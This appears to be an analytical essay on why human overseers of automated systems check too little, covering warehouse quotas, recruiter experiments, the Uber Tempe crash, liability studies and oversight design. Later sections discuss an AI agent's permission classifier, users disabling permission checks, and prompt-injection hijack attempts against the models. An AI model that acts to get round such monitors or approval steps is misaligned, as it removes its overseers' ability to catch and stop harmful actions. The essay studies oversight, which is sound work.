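The testers in Anthropic's experiment lost nothing when they approved a dangerous command. Overseers at work usually have something to lose, but often much less than their employer or the people an error harms. Someone who weighs only their own costs and benefits will check an item if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the item contains an error, *c* the chance that a check catches it, *L* the loss that person would bear if the error got through, and *k* the burden the check places on them.

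Suppose 1 item in 1,000 contains an error, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs the firm $10,000, each check saves the firm an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $8, so the firm wants its overseers to check everything. If the same error costs the overseer $1,000, perhaps through a lost bonus or a small risk of dismissal, each check saves the overseer an average of only $0.80, so the overseer does better to skip it. An overseer would have to lose more than $2,500 per error for checking to be worthwhile.

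With these losses, the overseer stops checking once errors are rarer than 1 in 400, while the firm wants checking to continue until errors are rarer than 1 in 4,000. A better machine whose error rate falls between those two may not help anyone who relies on it. At 1 error in 200 items, the overseer checks everything and misses a fifth of the errors, so 1 error per 1,000 items gets through. If the machine improves to 1 error in 1,000, the overseer stops checking, and 1 error per 1,000 items still gets through.

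Firms can also check too little. If one item in 10,000 has an error, and each error costs customers a further $40,000 that the firm doesn't pay, a check is worth $0.80 to the firm but $4 to the firm and its customers together.

Real overseers also have consciences and professional pride, and they rarely know the error rate. They may not pay for the checks either. At $40 an hour for a reviewer's time, a three-minute check costs the employer $2. The reviewer bears only the effort, unless a target makes those three minutes count against them.

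### Quotas and the price of an injury

The mismatch is reversed in a warehouse, where the picker suffers the injury, while the employer sets the pace and pays only part of the cost. In an example with invented numbers, a picker can spend 20 seconds fetching a step before lifting down a heavy box. Without the step, 1 lift in 100,000 causes an injury, and the step prevents 80% of these injuries. Each injury costs the picker $40,000 in pain and lost income, and costs the employer $10,000. The step is then worth $0.32 per lift to the picker and $0.08 to the employer, who pays $0.11 in wages for the 20 seconds.

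The picker would fetch the step if there were no quota. If fetching it means falling behind a quota, and avoiding the resulting risk of dismissal is worth more than $0.32 per lift to the picker, they have a good reason to skip a precaution that protects their own body. Several American states now regulate warehouse quotas.

The employer's share of the loss depends largely on insurance. According to UNC School of Law's *Do more robots really lead to fewer workplace accidents?*, workers' compensation laws generally protect American employers from civil suits over injuries. Employers pay for insurance that covers treatment and part of the lost wages, and the price often depends on their past claims. If one injury adds $20,000 to later premiums, the employer in the example loses $30,000 instead of $10,000. The step is then worth $0.24 per lift to the employer, more than twice its cost.

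But insurers base an employer's premiums on its claims rather than its injuries. An employer can reduce the number or cost of claims by preventing injuries, by discouraging workers from claiming, or by giving injured workers light duty so that the insurer pays no lost wages. Cases with missed days usually cost the most, so a firm gains most by avoiding those. It gains less by preventing a strain that builds up over years, because the worker may not claim until after moving to another employer. These incentives would favour roughly what Amazon reports, a large fall in injuries with missed days and, on a rough calculation, little change in the others. That doesn't prove that insurance costs caused the pattern.

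### Rewards for using AI

Some companies reward employees for how much AI they use. Bedard and colleagues write that firms treat the consumption of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as a measure of performance, and that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. An engineer who accepts 500 lines unread gets credit for all of them, but if she spends an hour reading them and then rejects them, she has added no code and used few tokens. Rewarding token use is slightly less perverse, since asking a second AI system to review the code also uses tokens, but a person's own careful reading doesn't increase either number.

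Approval steps create a similar problem even without a target, because the person who must approve an agent's actions is often the one waiting for it to finish. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this makes the user an overseer as well, and that AI products include instructions to "double-check" results but give people almost no way to do so. If an agent makes 100 requests a day, reading each one for a minute takes 100 minutes, while clicking through at three seconds each takes five. Clicking through saves the approver 95 minutes that day, and any harm comes later and may fall on someone else.

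One prediction is that overseers check less carefully when their employers reward speed. Bedard and colleagues describe what companies reward, but not how those rewards changed checking. Researchers could test the prediction directly by planting errors in reviewers' work, paying a random half of the reviewers for items cleared and the other half for errors found, and comparing how many errors each group caught.

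### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on the incentive to check varied the quality of the AI rather than the reward. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model like the one above, in which a recruiter can make an effort to get a decision right or accept the AI's advice. Suppose the effort is worthwhile to the recruiter only if the advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the advice is wrong 12% of the time, the recruiter always makes the effort and, in this model, never errs. If the AI's error rate falls to 8%, the recruiter stops making the effort, and 8% of decisions are wrong. This is sensible for the recruiter, and it is a problem only if a bad hire harms the firm more than it harms the recruiter.

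To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The profiles came from an international survey of adult skills, so every applicant had a known maths score. At random, recruiters got no AI, or AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them which. They earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 without it. These are the estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

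| Accuracy of the AI | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AI systems spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI made recruiters slower, so the experiment doesn't show that good AI makes people put in less effort than they would on their own. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, a second measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

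The evidence that less effort led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The table also implies that recruiters overrode about 95% of the weaker system's mistakes but only half of the better system's. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because recruiters got 28% of decisions wrong on their own. The percentages are regression estimates rather than simple counts, which may partly explain this.

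In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) concludes instead that an employer that cared only about these decisions should have left the recruiters out, because the 85% system alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than 10 percentage points. That holds for guessing maths scores, but a recruiter filling a real job may know things the software doesn't. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better system more favourably, which might have caused the difference, and calls for a replication that varies the wording separately. Collins expects the finding about time to hold up better than the one about accuracy.

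Experience helped recruiters only when the AI needed correcting. The near-perfect system raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters and 11 among experienced ones, who seem to have overruled it more often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the small gain from the weakest system.

### The crash in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A case fits the term only if the operator had little real control and those with more control took less of the blame.

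On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

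| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent but does not brake hard |
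| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

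Uber had made the operator's attention more important. If braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, Uber's software did not brake hard, and the operator had to handle the emergency. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. It had no safety division, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

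Uber could have discovered the problem. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control and had never received a reprimand. A few months before the crash, she had earned a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. In terms of the checking model, an operator gained nothing by watching the road on an uneventful night and was unlikely to face any consequences for watching television instead.

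The legal consequences were very uneven. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The prosecutor's office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Uber did, however, quickly settle with Herzberg's family (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*) and close its Tempe operation.

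### Was the driver simply at fault?

One could object that Vasquez was not a crumple zone. She had one main task, had three weeks of training for it and was clearly banned from using a phone. She broke that ban for an entire trip, then told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet, which its data contradicted. Elish's idea fits better when an operator does their best with a confusing machine. A piece in the Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether anyone could respond instantly in such a situation, but the NTSB's timings suggest that an attentive driver didn't need to.

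The objection is right about Vasquez, but it doesn't explain why Uber's test programme depended on one person staying alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators using phones, although it seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. It fired nine and retrained nine. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction deliberate, but also "a typical effect of automation complacency", and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It still named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. A commentary on the website Visual Expert finds that ranking surprising, given what the NTSB wrote about complacency and monitoring. The NTSB's findings are not verdicts, since its rules bar it from assigning fault.

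After Uber removed the second operator, the remaining one had to look away from the road now and then to log events on the tablet, so an operator who obeyed every rule could also have been looking down. If Vasquez's account had been true, Herzberg might still have died in the same way, and the operator would have been much harder to blame.

Vasquez's guilt doesn't make Uber any less responsible, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had enough control to deserve some blame, but prosecutors charged only her, even though Uber had controlled the software, the staffing and the supervision. When testing resumed in December 2018, the company put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on, and installed cameras that alerted the operators within seconds if the driver looked away. It could have taken at least the first two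 precautions before the crash.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Holding overseers liable might seem to solve the incentive problem, since it raises the loss they bear. The result depends on what they are liable for. In an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, participants acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

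| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but lost the lawsuit far more often after disagreeing with an AI that was right. Suppose a radiologist is 99% sure that a scan is clear, every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and losing one costs the radiologist $100,000. The expected loss from calling the scan clear is $560 without an AI and $750 if an AI has flagged the scan. A radiologist who compared this loss with the price of a $600 follow-up scan would order the follow-up only if the AI had flagged the first scan, even though the patient is equally likely to be ill in either case. In practice, patients or insurers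 pay for the follow-up, so the radiologist is more tempted to order it.

Liability therefore encourages radiologists to defer to the AI when it flags something, by ordering extra tests. When the AI finds nothing, they have less reason to be vigilant, because missing what the AI also missed is, if anything, easier to defend. This second effect is less certain, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be chance.

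The same group later tested whether a second look protects the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI alert, with the same harm to the patient in both versions. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Jurors can't see how carefully someone looked, so they may judge by the number of recorded steps, which gives hospitals a reason to add steps even if they don't catch more bleeds. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may actually help, because it forces the radiologist to form an independent opinion, but it also adds to the workload. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody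 knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses something.

The preference for agreement with AI extends beyond scans and American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose the doctor gave or the other one. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

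| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, and the German doctors clearly favoured agreement with the AI only for the unusual dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't discourage doctors from using AI. But judging by the same numbers, a doctor who has good reasons to overrule the AI may take a legal risk. Still, every average was above the midpoint of the scale, and one invented case about chemotherapy is weak evidence of how courts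 would treat other decisions.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies and found that they commonly allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. But people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, so the requirement offers reassurance without much protection. It also legitimises systems that the agency might otherwise have had to reject, and it moves responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the employee who operates it. Green would instead require the agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it, with the evidence open to public review. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, similarly complain that governance frameworks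 for AI agents list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone can do it.

The checking model shows why a firm might want an overseer who catches nothing. Suppose an error costs the firm $10,000, but only $6,000 if an employee shares the blame. At 1 error per 1,000 items, having the employee saves the firm an average of $4 per item, while each check costs $2. Nothing suggests that Uber kept an operator for this reason, since its unfinished software needed one, but a company with a more reliable system could have this motive.

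Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a weak check is better than none. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, and a 14% reduction in disasters would be worth having. Whether the rule reduces harm overall depends on how much it increases use of the system. If overseers stop 14% of harmful errors, total harm rises once the rule increases use by more than about 16% (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad systems amounts to saying that this increase is large. The increase is very hard to measure because nobody sees which systems an agency would have rejected without the rule.

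Another reply is that oversight fails mostly because organisations do it badly. Uber's changes after the crash support this, as does the finding that wrong AI advice misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones. Green can accept the point, since it is a reason to demand evidence that an oversight arrangement works before relying on it. The disagreement is then about the burden of proof. A rule like the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems could be part of Green's scheme if regulators tested overseers with planted errors, but not if they only confirmed that someone holds the job.

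People also do useful work that error rates measure poorly. A benefits officer can hear an appeal, explain a decision to the person it affects, or make an exception that an algorithm wouldn't make. These are good reasons to keep a person involved even if that person catches few of the algorithm's errors. They apply only if the officer has the time and authority to depart from the algorithm's output and doesn't expect to be punished for it.

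## Ways to redesign the remaining job

A benefits officer who is allowed to overrule an algorithm but has one minute per case will rarely do so. An employer can give the officer more time, fewer cases, different cases or clearer authority, and can make similar changes to a warehouse picker's job. Each of these changes can fail, sometimes by moving the problem to someone else.

### Limits on pace

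California's warehouse quota law took effect in January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, employers must tell each worker in writing what the quota is and what happens to anyone who misses it. They can't punish workers for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that leaves no time to eat, take rest breaks, use the toilet or follow safety rules. Workers who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks can demand their own speed records for the past 90 days.

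The law helps workers challenge a quota, but it sets no maximum speed. A picker who takes 11 seconds per item needs 55 minutes to pick 300 items, so a quota of 300 an hour leaves five minutes free. That might be enough time to use the toilet, but the pace might still be far too fast for the picker's shoulder.

An employer can also avoid setting a numerical quota by rating workers against their colleagues. There is then no fixed target to disclose, and everyone who speeds up makes the job harder for the rest. California's labour commissioner objected to Amazon's "peer-to-peer" evaluation system, and in 2024 the state fined the company $5.9 million (Fortune, *California fines Amazon $5.9 million*, 2024). The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 alleged failures to give workers at two warehouses written quotas (404 Media, *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*).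 Amazon appealed (SHRM, *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law*). A fine of $100 is less than five hours' pay for a typical order filler, so it may not deter a company that gains much from a faster pace.

New York passed a similar quota law in 2022 and added an injury-reduction law in December 2024, effective June 2025. Large warehouse employers must now train workers to avoid injury and have an ergonomist evaluate the risk of muscle and joint injuries, as Holmes and Deker explain in *New York Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Approved*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the evaluation must consider the pace of work. This requirement addresses the cause of strains more directly than a rule about toilet breaks, but it depends on employers acting on the findings.

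Injuries in New York warehouses rose after the state passed its quota law. They reached 11.5 per 100 full-time workers in 2023, up 30% from the year before, according to *New Data Show Warehouse Injuries in New York Skyrocketing*, a briefing from the workers' rights group NELP. The law was new and the industry was growing quickly, so the rise doesn't show that the law failed, but there is no sign of an early benefit either. Nationally, the warehouse injury rate fell from 4.6 to 4.4 between 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), but a national rate is too broad to show the effect of laws in a few states. Researchers could learn more by comparing warehouses on either side of New York's border before and after June 2025.

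### Amazon's settlement with the safety regulator

In December 2024 Amazon settled OSHA's cases over back injuries and other strains at ten of its sites. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon would assess the risk of such injuries at the warehouses and delivery stations that federal OSHA oversees, update the assessments every year, put someone in charge of ergonomics at each site and test better equipment. Workers can report problems anonymously, and Amazon and OSHA meet twice a year to review injury trends. None of the announced commitments limits how fast people must work. Amazon also paid a $145,000 penalty, less than a dollar for each worker covered.

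Amazon reports that in 2025, the settlement's first full year, its recordable injury rate in US warehousing fell by 16%, while its rate of injuries with missed days did not change. The improvement must have come from injuries without missed days, the kind that was more common in robotic warehouses. One would hope for this result from better ergonomics, but Amazon was also adding robots that lift and sort parcels, which could explain the fall instead. Its warehouses in states that run their own safety programmes, such as California, were outside the settlement and could serve as a comparison, but Amazon's figures don't separate them from the rest.

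Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. In 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), and 38% of Amazon's US workers worked at sites where the rate had risen since 2023. A further 16% drop would leave the rate roughly 50% above the goal. The two-year settlement expires this month unless the parties have changed its term.

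### Rotation and rest

Amazon had already adopted job rotation at some of the sites OSHA cited. Whether rotation prevents injuries or only spreads them across more workers depends on how harm builds up. Suppose one person picks for eight hours while another does light work, then they switch to four hours of each. If every hour of picking does the same damage, the total is unchanged and two people now share it. If each person's damage grows with the square of their hours, the total falls from 64 units to 32 (16 for each person). Rotation does little good if the second job strains the same muscles.

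Trial evidence for job rotation is disappointing. In a year-long trial in the Brazilian textile industry, Comper and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned production areas to rotation, which did not significantly reduce sick leave for muscle and joint problems. Short breaks did better in a field study from 2000. Galinsky and colleagues gave data-entry workers an extra five minutes of rest in each hour that otherwise had no break. The workers reported less discomfort and eyestrain, and they entered as much data as before in less time. However, data entry is lighter work than picking, and less discomfort does not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

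Breaks should help overseers too, since Mackworth's clock-watchers recovered after a half-hour break. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and suggest alternating between doing a task with AI and without it, which would also keep people's skills in use. They propose these measures for AI agents but haven't tested them.

Without extra staff, breaks can make a queue much worse. If a reviewer can check 10 items an hour and receives 9, each item takes an average of an hour to clear, including the wait. Five minutes of rest per hour cuts the reviewer's capacity to about 9.2 items and raises the average time to about six hours. The reviewer would then feel pressure to skip breaks or rush checks. To prevent this, the employer has to pay for cover or accept fewer checks.

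### Fewer and larger decisions

An AI agent can finish a coherent piece of work and show the user all the changes together, instead of asking for approval of each command. Someone with 20 minutes to review 100 requests has 12 seconds for each. If the agent groups the same work into five batches, the user has four minutes for each and can see how the steps fit together.

Reviewing an agent's actions in batches works only if the agent can undo them. It still has to ask before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because a user who finds them in the batch is too late to stop them. Users may also skim a large batch. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests after setting standing rules blocked fewer of the agent's excessive actions, so reducing the number of decisions doesn't guarantee better ones.

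If software requests permission too often, users find ways to stop the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about 48% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Screening and the cases it leaves

Software can also check every action and involve a person only when it finds a problem. People then see far fewer harmless requests, which should help with the problem of rare failures. Claude Code's classifier, for example, blocks actions it flags as dangerous, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking for approval of each action.

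The cases reviewers still see are harder, like the items a robot arm leaves to a human picker. Suppose a reviewer spends five seconds on each of 10,000 actions, or about 14 hours in total. Software then allows the obviously safe actions and blocks the obviously dangerous ones, leaving 220 unclear cases that take three minutes each. The reviewer still has 11 hours of difficult work.

Accuracy also falls, even if the reviewer is just as skilled and attentive. With a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages for harmless and dangerous items, a reviewer catches 84% of dangerous items and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless ones. If *d′* is only 1 for the unclear cases, the same reviewer catches 69% and wrongly rejects 31%. A manager who compared these figures might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

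Nobody sees the dangerous actions that the software wrongly allows. An employer can find some of them by sending the reviewer a random sample of allowed actions, which would also add some easier cases to the reviewer's work. The sampling has to continue after updates, because software that improves overall can still make new mistakes. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the updated version caught about half of the new attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

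### Planted errors

To check whether baggage screeners are paying attention, airport software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and afterwards tells the screener whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output in the same way. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Employers can plant errors to measure how many people catch, which also makes errors less rare. If 100 of 10,000 items are dangerous, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible catches only about 10 of them. If the employer plants another 1,000 dangerous items, a tenth of all items are dangerous. The best threshold for rejecting an item then falls from 3.3 to 2.1, and the reviewer catches about 46 of the 100 real ones. But the reviewer also has 10% more items to check and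 wrongly rejects about 180 harmless items instead of 5.

This calculation assumes that people can't tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors all look alike, reviewers may learn to spot them without getting better at finding real errors. Planted errors also have to be removed before they do harm, which is easy with a picture of a gun but harder with a false prescription in a patient's record.

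Scores for individuals are unreliable. Someone who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 35% and 93%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance, and that people may try to raise their scores instead of checking more carefully. A manager can avoid some of these problems by pooling a team's results and using them to judge the job, including its hours and screens.

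### Checking a sample

In Utah's acne programme, the physician approves cases in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews them afterwards up to the 500th, and then reviews only a weekly sample. The first two stages can prevent or quickly correct individual mistakes, while the weekly sample mainly shows whether the system as a whole is still working.

If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and the physician checks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

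1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For 20 cases and a 1% error rate, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| Cases checked | 1% of prescriptions wrong | 5% of prescriptions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% |

(The weekly sample of 20 is an example, not Nolla's actual figure.)

A physician who reviews 20 cases a week would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, a system that writes 1,000 prescriptions a week would have issued about 150 wrong ones. The figures in the table also depend on the physician recognising every error in the sample. A physician who recognises half of them has only about a 10% chance of finding any in a week.

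If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These limits apply only while the software and the patients stay the same, so a major update would be a good reason to return to full review.

Sampling suits mistakes that are common enough to show up in a sample and mild enough to correct later. It probably works better for a treatment that can irritate the skin than for a drug that can stop someone's heart. A physician can also find more errors per hour by sampling unusual patients or new drugs more heavily, if those are the cases the software gets wrong.

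### Authority, time and a clear role

Someone who finds an error needs the power to act on it. The EU AI Act splits the duty to provide that power between the companies that build high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, builders must design a system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it poses a serious risk.

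Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could appoint a well-trained overseer with a stop button and still give that person ten seconds per case, though a regulator might say that this isn't effective oversight. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

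In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience what they would need to oversee an AI system that grades. They had 20 minutes to oversee the system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading the answers themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the format had drawn them back into old grading habits.

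They wanted to know what they were responsible for, where the AI tended to fail and how it had reached each grade. They also wanted to contribute something useful and to talk to other overseers. They designed screens that grouped answers by type. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject button for individual tests so that users wouldn't feel obliged to grade them all, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them.

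The checks that overseers find meaningful may miss errors. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. Another checked tests with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. If everyone took the first approach, overly generous grades would stand. Some participants wanted a human-like AI colleague to discuss cases with, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. The workshops were small and show what overseers prefer, but they did not measure how many errors people caught.

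The hard cases left after screening are a strain to handle, but workers may still welcome them. One participant would start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". An employer could offer these cases as skilled work and allow enough time for them, instead of treating each one as another item in the queue.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the person at the screen. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases and repair the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. For example, while a radiologist can correct one report, someone has to notice that the software now reads scans from a new machine less accurately. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers shouldn't benefit from approving the output, and that employers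 should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

### Whether to keep the human approval

Some approval steps may not be worth keeping. Anthropic's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than its 1,053 testers did, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person spends three seconds on each approval. At the testers' rate, adding that person to the classifier would stop one additional dangerous command per 1.75 million approvals, which would take about 1,460 hours. At $100 an hour, that time costs about $146,000, so the approval step is worthwhile only if the command would have done more damage than that.

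Most commands can't do much harm, but deleting a company's customer records can. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A person who reads such a change carefully should catch more problems than testers who were clicking through routine requests.

Many users have already stopped checking, so for them automated screening adds a check where there was none. Anthropic also reports that teams using the classifier complete about 25% more pull requests, though those teams may already have been more productive. In Anthropic's security tests, none of 720 attempts to hijack the latest Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded with the classifier on, but this is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without it.

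One argument for keeping a person in the loop is accountability. "Somebody should be responsible for the grade", a participant in the workshops said, adding that this couldn't be the AI. A student who fails an exam needs someone who can explain the grade and change it. But that person doesn't have to approve every grade in advance. A university could name a lecturer who answers for the system, hears appeals and can switch it off. This would be fairer than blaming a tutor who had 15 seconds per answer, and it would make the person who chose the system responsible for it.

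Unforeseen failures are a stronger reason for caution. A classifier may miss a kind of danger its designers never imagined, and it will then miss it in every session. People vary more, so one of them may notice something odd. But the testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so a tired person at an approval prompt is a poor defence against surprises. Someone with time to investigate unusual sessions has a better chance. The 1,460 hours spent clicking would cover about nine months of that person's work.
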